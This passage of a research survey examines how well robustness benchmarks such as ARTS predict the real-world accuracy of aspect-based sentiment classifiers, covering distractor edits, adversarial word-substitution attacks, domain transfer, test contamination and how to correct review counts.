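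The table shows accuracy on the edited sentences. The BERT figures come from Xing and colleagues, and the RoBERTa figures come from the classifier that Wu and colleagues built DINER on.

| Classifier | Laptops: REVTGT | REVNON | ADDDIFF | Restaurants: REVTGT | REVNON | ADDDIFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 65.0 | 71.9 | 71.0 | 63.0 | 83.3 | 79.2 |
| CVIB (built on BERT) | 60.1 | 78.5 | 74.9 | 68.3 | 74.3 | 79.2 |
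| RoBERTa | 62.5 | 85.9 | 76.3 | 64.1 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| DINER (built on RoBERTa) | 65.0 | 86.7 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 83.6 | 86.1 |

The size of CVIB's advantage depends heavily on the baseline. Chang and colleagues report an accuracy of 77.5% on the whole restaurant half of ARTS, including the original reviews, against 71.6% for the same network without their method and 57.8% for plain BERT. But Xing and colleagues' published scores for BERT work out to about 77%, and Wu and colleagues got 78.6% when they trained BERT themselves. CVIB has no clear lead over those two results on restaurants, though it leads the corresponding laptop results by 1 to 3 points.

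CVIB is weakest on REVTGT, which Chang and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of detecting a reversal that changes only a few words. The method itself may also contribute, because it keeps information that predicts the label in the training data. If "not" seldom affects the label there, training does little to preserve it, and "not" is often all that REVTGT changes. The opinion on the fries usually agrees with the opinion on the burgers, so it helps predict the label and training favors keeping it. Compression alone therefore cannot filter out a misleading clue that predicts the same labels as a useful one.

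The weights are also the same for every sentence, so they can remove a kind of information entirely, but they cannot remove "soggy" when the target is the burgers and keep it when the target is the fries. That selection still depends on the rest of the network.

Chang and colleagues ran one test on unedited text from another domain. A network trained on restaurant reviews scored 77.4% on laptop reviews with CVIB and 74.3% without it. When the network was trained on laptop reviews and tested on restaurant reviews, CVIB raised the score by 2 points. The method seems to help with unfamiliar reviews, though most of these contain no conflicting opinions.

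DINER raised ARS from 56.3% to 59.4% on laptops and from 60.0% to 64.0% on restaurants. Most of the improvement came from classifying reversed target opinions more accurately, rather than from being less affected by distractors. On restaurants, accuracy rose by 6.6 points on REVTGT but by only 0.9 points, or about four sentences, on REVNON. The 2.6-point gain on ADDDIFF is close to the 2.1-point gain on the original reviews.

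This would make sense if DINER mainly weakens the learned link between a target's name and a sentiment, since a network that associates steak with praise may label a steak positive even when the review calls it terrible. However, correcting only for the review's context raised overall accuracy more than correcting only for the target's name (by 2.5 points against 1.3 on restaurants). Wu and colleagues don't break those two results down by operation, so the reason for the REVTGT gain is uncertain.

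GPT-3.5 Turbo had an ARS of 46.4% on laptops and 45.0% on restaurants. It was prompted, so fine-tuning on the 2014 reviews cannot explain its failures. Its accuracy on the restaurant half of ARTS was 79.2%, about the same as BERT's, but its ARS was 13 points lower, so its errors were spread over more groups. Its macro F1 was only 61.3, which suggests that many of the errors came from one label, probably neutral.

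### Showing the network where the target is

Another approach is to make the target easier to find. In *Aspect Is Not You Need*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2022) train a network to treat a sentence the same way when a placeholder replaces the target's name. For example, "I had a delicious shrimp" should get the same label with "shrimp" blanked out. They report that this training raised BERT's ARS from 54.8% to 64.6% on restaurants and from 50.9% to 58.8% on laptops.

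The starting scores in that comparison come from Xing and colleagues' paper, so different training settings may account for part of the gain. When Cao and colleagues added their method to a stronger network that also uses grammatical links, the gains were only 2.6 and 2.8 points.

In their most interesting result, a network that reads the sentence and the target's name separately was trained with the new method. Its ARS on restaurants was 26.6% when the input contained the name and 60.0% when it contained the placeholder. One likely reason is that the placeholder shows where the target is in the sentence, so the network doesn't have to work it out. Ma and colleagues indicated the target's position more simply, by putting markers on either side of it, and their RoBERTa classifier reached a macro F1 of 72.6 on the laptop half of ARTS and 74.0 on the restaurant half. If a network fails because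 it cannot locate the target, changing the training data may be needlessly indirect.

### Repeated use of the same test

A method can overfit ARTS even if it never trains on the edits, because researchers can choose a design based on its test scores. Ma and colleagues warn that most earlier methods did not use a separate development set (data reserved for such choices) and may have overfitted the test set.

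Wu and colleagues compare six ways of combining DINER's branches. Accuracy on the restaurant half of ARTS ranges from 61.4% to 82.5%, and they report the highest figure as DINER's result. If they used these results to choose the design, that figure is probably a little too high. DINER's gains of 3 to 4 points in ARS are small enough for such an error to matter, and Wu and colleagues call for tests on more datasets and other kinds of edit.

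Newer work has focused on generating better training sentences. *CoBA* (2025) argues that minimal edits leave the training data too uniform, because each new sentence must stay close to an old one. Training on its more varied generated text worked better than training on counterfactual edits in most comparisons on sentiment and on deciding whether one sentence follows from another.

*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) keeps the edits but checks them before training. Accuracy on counterfactual test pairs rose from 62.8% to 68.7% with edits from a prompted model alone, and to 74.6% with the checked edits. Checking labels improves on earlier generators, some of which produced wrong labels. But the test pairs are the same general kind of example as the added training data, and on the ordinary test reviews the checked edits raised accuracy only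 from 87.2% to 88.4%.

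## What these tests can and cannot say about reliability in use

A restaurant chain that plans to classify its reviews by machine needs to know how many the classifier will get wrong. A score on ARTS or a similar test predicts this only if several conditions hold. The edited sentences must have correct labels and read roughly like real ones, and their conflicting opinions must be about as hard to classify as those in customers' reviews. The chain must know how common such conflicts are in its own reviews. The results must also hold for reviews from other sources, and the test's answers must not have been in the classifier's training data.

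### Edits that change the right answer

An attack on a sentiment classifier should change the classifier's answer without changing the correct answer. In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) checked whether attacks do this. They ran six attacks on neural networks, then asked crowdworkers to judge how natural some of the texts produced by the best three sounded, and whether each text's sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell.

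The table gives their judgements, in percent, for short Yelp reviews on which each attack had cut a network's accuracy from 97% to about 75%. TextFooler replaces words with similar ones, using only the classifier's scores. HotFlip and TYC also use the network's internal calculations.

| Text | Natural | Original sentiment | Opposite sentiment | Cannot tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited reviews | 72 | 86 | 6 | 7 |
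| TextFooler | 74 | 69 | 21 | 10 |
| HotFlip | 48 | 57 | 27 | 15 |
| TYC | 28 | 33 | 33 | 34 |

The researchers sampled texts that had switched the classifier's answer between positive and negative, so a worker who reported the opposite of the original label was agreeing with the classifier. By that measure, about a quarter of HotFlip's successes were not errors. The percentages are rough, because the sample included only 50 texts per attack and the workers did not always agree with the label even on unedited reviews.

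TextFooler's texts sounded as natural as real reviews, but a fifth of the judgements on them gave the opposite sentiment. Checking only fluency, as was done for TextFlint's edits, would therefore miss many wrong labels.

These error rates don't apply to ARTS or to the expert contrast sets. An attack keeps any edit that changes the classifier's answer, and reversing the text's sentiment is an easy way to change it. The ARTS program doesn't use a classifier, so it has no such bias, though some clumsy or doubtful sentences survived the human checks. The judges knew the intended answers, so it is also unclear how often an ordinary reader would choose the gold label. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether a score of 90% is poor or close to the best possible.

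Otmakhova and colleagues used a stricter check for FLUKE. Their annotators labelled edited sentences without seeing the original labels, and the researchers discarded those labelled neutral. These steps make the remaining labels more dependable, but discarding neutral sentences also removes some of the ambiguous ones that a classifier has to handle in use.

### Semantic robustness

A different objection is that many robustness tests make changes too small to matter. In *The King is Naked*, La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2022) criticise a definition of robustness that language researchers borrowed from work on images. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, or a point in space. Under this definition, the network is robust if its answer stays the same whenever these points move by less than a small distance ε.

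La Malfa and Kwiatkowska point out that almost all the points within that distance correspond to no word. Those that do can be the wrong words, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers. "Good" and "bad" may therefore be neighbours, and the definition would then require the same answer for opposite opinions. Swapping single words also cannot turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller", which a competent classifier should recognise as praise too.

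They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as "negate the opinion" or "add an opinion of the opposite polarity", generates new texts whose correct labels are known. Let *p* be the model's performance on the original task and *p*′ its performance on the generated texts, with 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect accuracy. The model is robust to the rule if

average *p*′ ≥ *p* − τ,

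where τ is the largest acceptable drop. The model has to be right after the edit, whether or not the right answer has changed. REVTGT and REVNON both fit this definition.

In one set of experiments, making classifiers robust to tiny word changes did little to help them with mixed opinions. A simple network trained on film reviews scored 47% on template sentences such as "A very bad plot for a very good movie", where guessing would score 50%. Training that guarantees stable answers for changes within a small ε lowered this to 29%. For a convolutional network, the same training made no statistically significant difference. A test based on tiny word changes is therefore a poor substitute for one that adds or reverses opinions.

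### Generated conflicts and natural ones

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska also tested BERT on templates and on natural sentences from the set that Barnes, Øvrelid and Velldal collected. BERT was 90% accurate on ordinary film-review sentences.

| Phenomenon | BERT on templates | BERT on natural sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 79% | 86% |
| Mixed sentiment | 70% | 60% |
| Sarcasm | 85% | 71% |

Scores on the templates and on natural sentences differ by 6 to 13 points, and neither set is consistently higher, although the researchers consider them comparable. BERT scores highest on sarcasm in the templates, but on natural sentences it scores higher on negation than on sarcasm.

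Classifiers rank differently on the two kinds of mixed sentence. The simple network that scored 47% on the templates scored 70% on the natural sentences, 10 points above BERT. Much of this may be a selection effect, because the natural sentences are ones an earlier BERT model got wrong. Scores on them therefore don't estimate accuracy on ordinary mixed reviews either.

The results for BERT-PT, the best of the nine classifiers on ARTS, allow a comparison without that selection. BERT-PT was 80% to 82% accurate on restaurant sentences with added or reversed non-target opinions, but 64% accurate on the 122 restaurant instances with naturally conflicting opinions. This gap is too large for the small sample to explain. For laptops, it was 76% to 84% accurate on the edited sentences and 59% accurate on the natural conflicts.

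The generated distractors were easier than the natural ones, even though ARTS is meant to be difficult. One likely reason is that the program works best with explicitly worded opinions. Another is that natural conflicts more often involve a neutral target.

### How often opinions conflict

Even a perfectly realistic distractor test would not give an overall error rate, because it leaves out how often customers write conflicting opinions. If a share *q* of sentences contains an opposing opinion, and accuracy is *a*₁ on those sentences and *a*₀ on the rest, then

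overall accuracy = (1 − *q*) × *a*₀ + *q* × *a*₁.

As a hypothetical example, if 18% of sentences in ordinary reviews contain an opposing opinion, and a classifier is 90% accurate without one and 65% accurate with one, its overall accuracy is 0.82 × 90% + 0.18 × 65% = 85.5%. In the restaurant half of ARTS, about 67% of instances contain an opposing opinion. With that mix, the same classifier would score about 73%, which is correct for the test set but understates its accuracy on ordinary reviews.

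Although the distractors lower the classifier's average score by only 4.5 points, that average can hide a large error in what the user wants to count. Suppose a restaurant's reviews mention the service 100 times, and 40 of these mentions are complaints inside otherwise positive reviews. If the classifier misreads 35% of the complaints as positive and gets every other mention right, its accuracy is 86%, but the manager's report shows 26 complaints instead of 40.

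Missed complaints also distort comparisons between restaurants. Another restaurant might also have 40 complaints about service, but in reviews that are negative throughout. If the classifier misses only 10% of those complaints, the report shows 36. The first restaurant then seems to have better service only because its customers liked the food.

A manager could correct such counts with reliable error rates. Let *c* be the true share of complaints, *m* the share of complaints that the classifier misses, and *f* the share of other mentions that it wrongly calls complaints. The reported share is *r* = *c*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *c*)*f*, which gives

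*c* = (*r* − *f*)/(1 − *m* − *f*).

With *r* = 0.26, *m* = 0.35 and *f* = 0, the correction gives the true 40%. But *m* has to be measured on similar reviews. If the manager used a 20% error rate from a generated test with easier distractors, the corrected figure would be only 32.5%.

### One-sided errors in recent language models

Recent models make one-sided errors of this kind on real reviews. *Language-Specific Sentiment Polarity Biases in Encoder and Large Language Model Classification* (Rajiv, Kothur and Reddy, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 250 positive and 250 negative Amazon reviews in French. The labels came from star ratings, and three-star reviews were excluded. Each model classified 99.2% of the negative reviews correctly, but only 91.6% to 94.4% of the positive ones.

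Between 67% and 79% of the misclassified positive reviews contained words such as "mais" (but), "problème" or "malheureusement" (unfortunately). In these reviews, a broadly satisfied customer had mentioned a specific fault, which fits the idea that the complaint acted as a distractor. The evidence is only suggestive, because each model misclassified only 14 to 21 positive reviews. Rajiv and colleagues also give no matching figure for the positive reviews that the models classified correctly, which matters because "mais" is common in any French text.

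A count of negative reviews can be far off even when most of the labels are right. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 French reviews are positive. At its measured error rates, GPT-5.4 would label about 76 of the positive reviews as negative, along with 99 of the 100 negative ones. The company would see 175 negative reviews instead of 100, although 92% of the labels were right.

Results on film reviews are similar. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (Tichý, Marklová and colleagues, 2026), recent models agreed with the labels on 92% to 95% of short extracts. Most disagreements involved mixed sentiment, and some were matters of opinion. Each extract's label comes from the rating of the whole review, so an extract that praises the acting can be labelled negative because the critic disliked the film. A model that classifies such an extract as positive may be correct even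 though it disagrees with the label.

### Reviews from another source

The standard restaurant reviews come from one New York website and date from 2006. In *Aspect Based Sentiment Analysis into the Wild*, Brun and Nikoulina (2018) tested whether systems trained on such reviews still work on newer ones. They took 585 random restaurant reviews from Foursquare, written between 2009 and 2018 in many countries, and had an expert linguist label their 1,006 sentences by the rules of the 2016 SemEval competition.

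The table compares a system built on hand-designed linguistic features with a neural one. It gives F1 for finding the aspects, accuracy for polarity when the correct aspects are supplied, and F1 for doing both tasks together.

| System | Task | SemEval reviews | Foursquare reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Find the aspects | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Feature-based | Polarity of given aspects | 87.3 | 88.7 |
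| Feature-based | Both | 63.0 | 56.9 |
| Neural | Find the aspects | 69.9 | 62.9 |
| Neural | Polarity of given aspects | 80.2 | 86.0 |
| Neural | Both | 54.9 | 52.5 |

Finding the aspects was harder on the new reviews, but judging polarity was no harder, and for the neural system it was clearly easier. That system's 5.8-point gain is too large to be chance in samples of roughly 1,000 opinions, but the other system's 1.4-point gain could be. Brun and Nikoulina credit the shorter sentences, which averaged 8 words instead of 12.8 and rarely contained more than one opinion. Because the new reviews had fewer distractors, a system could do badly on ARTS and still judge polarity well on Foursquare.

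The scores for both tasks together are more relevant to actual use, because nobody supplies the correct aspects for a new review. ARTS always provides the target, so it cannot measure the errors that come from failing to find it, which were the bigger problem in this study. However, a single annotator assigned the labels, so nobody measured how often a second expert would have disagreed.

Transfer between products gives a similar result. *It is Simple Sometimes* (2024) trained models on laptop reviews and tested them on restaurant reviews, and vice versa. Scores generally fell, most of all when finding the words that name an aspect.

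Moving a classifier from reviews to other kinds of text can be harder still. In *Attribution-Guided Masking for Robust Cross-Domain Sentiment Classification* (2026), a training method meant to even out differences between sources left a performance gap of about 2 points on film, product and hotel reviews, but 26 points on Twitter posts. RoBERTa outperformed BERT on familiar text but had the larger gap on the hardest transfer. The paper suggests that RoBERTa is better at exploiting shortcuts that work only in the training domain. If so, a good score on familiar reviews is a weak guide to performance on other text.

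### Do perturbation scores predict accuracy on new text?

No published study seems to compare scores on distractor tests with error rates in a deployed sentiment system. Few studies relate scores on any kind of edited text to accuracy on new domains, and the most thorough of them used edits that preserve meaning.

In *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness* (2022), Ng, Cho and colleagues trained hundreds of classifiers to predict star ratings, each in one of ten categories of Amazon reviews, then tested them on the other nine. A program made ten slightly altered versions of each test review. The researchers recorded the share of versions that received the classifier's most common answer and averaged it over the reviews, calling the result "smoothness". If a classifier gave eight of a review's ten versions the same rating, that review would count as 0.8 in the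 average.

Smoothness explained 97% of the variation in accuracy on new categories among RoBERTa classifiers and 66% among convolutional networks. The rank correlations (Kendall's τ) were 0.83 and 0.68, so if no classifiers tied, the smoother of two classifiers was also the more accurate in about 92% and 84% of pairs. The relationship was almost as strong on reviews of medicines, which were unlike any of the training text.

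This is real evidence that stability and accuracy go together, but it doesn't justify predicting a restaurant chain's error rate from ARTS:

- The researchers altered reviews from the new category itself. They did not carry over a score from some other set of reviews.
- To turn smoothness into a predicted accuracy, they fitted a line to other classifiers' accuracies on the new category, which requires labelled reviews from it.
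- They deliberately trained some classifiers on partly wrong labels to get a wide range of quality. A wide range makes a strong correlation easier to find than it would be among a few good products.
- When they compared different network designs, the correlation fell to 0.59. A simpler measure based on the classifiers' own confidence did better, at 0.67.

A classifier that never changes its answer also scores well on smoothness. It would do poorly on tests that reverse the target opinion, so those tests might predict accuracy better. Nobody appears to have measured this on a comparable scale.

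The evidence for large language models is much weaker. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (Yang, Tab and colleagues, 2024) compared performance under attack with performance on Indian shopping reviews and medical diagnosis. It found no clear correlation for a small Llama 2 model, a negative one for a larger Llama 2 model, and a positive one for Mixtral. Each correlation is based on a few data points from three ways of running the model, and the tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so the change in sign may reflect the choice of tasks more than any difference between the models.

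Work on other tasks shows that a change in training can make a model more accurate on unfamiliar text but less accurate on text with small edits. In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) removed the easiest 90% of the training examples for a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. Average accuracy on unfamiliar test sets rose from 61.7% to 65.8%, but accuracy on small adversarial edits fell, and accuracy on ordinary examples fell from 89.6% to 62.6%. Training on additional datasets helped with both unfamiliar text and edits.

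Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, address realism more directly, though for models that answer questions about a passage. They argue that it is unclear how well artificial edits represent real ones, so they tested models on naturally occurring changes to the passages. These changes also lowered the performance of models, including large language models. Training on artificial edits helped with the natural ones but did not close the gap. Artificial edits therefore seem to capture part of what makes real variation difficult, at least in that task.

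### Text that the tests leave out

ARTS covers English reviews of laptops and restaurants, and mostly opinions stated in explicit words. Liskowski and Jankowski name small, specialised datasets and a focus on English as common limits of the field. Newer datasets are broader. *A Retail-Corpus for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (Şilcenco, Machado and colleagues, 2025) labels eight aspects in 10,814 reviews of shops in several languages. GPT-4 and Llama 3 both exceeded 85% accuracy on it, but the reviews were unedited, so these scores don't separately measure accuracy on reviews with conflicting opinions.

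Distractors may also appear in different places in other languages. Japanese reviewers often open with something like "I liked it, but" before describing a fault. Rajiv and colleagues found that a smaller multilingual model, mDeBERTa, misread 39 of 250 negative Japanese reviews as positive, and 97% of those errors involved indirect criticism or a positive framing. The three large language models correctly classified 82% to 85% of the reviews that mDeBERTa had missed. In French, the large models made the lopsided errors instead. A single robustness score in English would not have predicted either pattern.

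Distractors are also only one source of error. Mammar Kouadri, Ouziri and colleagues (2021) found in *Quality of Sentiment Analysis Tools* that each of six sentiment tools sometimes gave different labels to texts with the same meaning. One tool gave a positive label to a headline about Trump softening his stance on Chinese technology and a negative label to one about him dropping restrictions on Chinese investment. Such errors can occur without an opposing opinion, and a distractor test is not designed to detect them.

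### Test sentences that a model may have seen

The 2014 reviews have been public for over a decade, and ARTS has been public since 2020. Large language models are trained on so much of the internet that their training data may include the test sentences and the answers. *On the Robustness of ChatGPT* (2023) avoided a well-known collection of language tests because ChatGPT might have been trained on all of it.

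Exposure to test sentences during training doesn't always raise a model's score. A model that had memorized only the 2014 sentences would do well on the originals but might repeat the old answer after REVTGT, which would make it look less robust than it is. The old answer is still right on REVNON and ADDDIFF, so there memorization would make the model look more robust. A model that had memorized ARTS itself could pass all three tests. Without access to the training data, an outsider can't easily tell these cases apart.

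New edits of recent reviews would mostly avoid the problem, and the ARTS operations make them easy to produce. Another option is to keep the test private. Tichý and colleagues withhold their test inputs and model outputs partly for this reason, although their film-review extracts come from a public dataset released in 2005.

### People who search for failures

A good score on a fixed test is also weak evidence that a classifier will withstand someone trying to fool it. Suppose the classifier gets 1% of the possible rewordings of each text wrong. It would score about 99% on a test with one random rewording per text. But someone who tried 300 rewordings of the same text would find at least one failure with probability 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, if the failures were independent.

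In *Elephant in the Room*, searching for a damaging one-word change to film-review sentences cut one network's accuracy from 78.8% to 49.9% with TextFooler and to 30.1% with HotFlip. Some of those changes will have reversed the true sentiment, so the real loss of accuracy was smaller. On short restaurant and business reviews, which use plainer words of praise and complaint, one-word changes lowered accuracy by only 4 to 10 percentage points.

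Saving the successful attacks as a new fixed test doesn't solve the problem. Xu, Zhong and colleagues gave the attack texts to a BERT classifier that the attacks had not targeted. TextFooler's texts, the best by human judgement, were the least effective at fooling it. TextFooler changes as little as possible and stops once the original classifier's answer switches, so its texts exploit that classifier's weaknesses. BERT's good score on them doesn't mean that it would withstand a new attack aimed at it.

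### Tests as diagnosis

People who build these tests can reply that many of the objections overlook the tests' purpose. A diagnostic test is meant to identify which words a classifier relies on, and it can do this with sentences that customers seldom write.

VADER, one of the tools that Mammar Kouadri and colleagues describe, illustrates the argument clearly because its rules are known. It halves the weight of sentiment words before "but" and raises the weight of those after it by half. If "tasty" scores +2 and "soggy" scores −2, the total for "Tasty burgers, but soggy fries" is 1 − 3 = −2, which is negative. This may be a fair guess at the overall sentiment, but it is wrong about the burgers because the rule ignores the target. The rule is at fault however often such sentences occur, though their frequency affects how much harm it does.

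Nobody can read a neural network's rules directly, so researchers have to infer them from its answers. CapsBERT's ordinary accuracy on laptop reviews did not show that it made little use of the target, but its results on the edited sentences in ARTS did. That finding would hold even if no customer had ever written such a sentence.

Knowing the fault also helps to predict what happens when the text changes. If the company using the invented classifier, which has 85.5% overall accuracy, redesigns its survey to ask for one good thing and one bad thing about each visit, nearly every answer will contain opposing opinions. Accuracy could then fall towards 65%, a drop the company could not predict from the old average alone.

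The reply works better for failures than for passes, and it works for failures only when their cause is clear. An error on a garbled sentence may come from the grammar. A classifier may pass after retraining because it has learned patterns in the generator's output, as probably happened with the classifier that had no access to the target. A company also can't learn from a diagnosis whether the fault is common enough to be worth fixing.

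To measure how reliable a classifier is in use, a company needs a random sample of its own reviews, labelled by people who have not seen the classifier's answers. It should count errors separately for sentences with and without conflicting opinions, and for praise and complaints. Measuring an accuracy of 65% to within 5 points takes about 350 sentences with conflicting opinions. If 18% of sentences contain them, someone has to read about 1,900 sentences to find that many.
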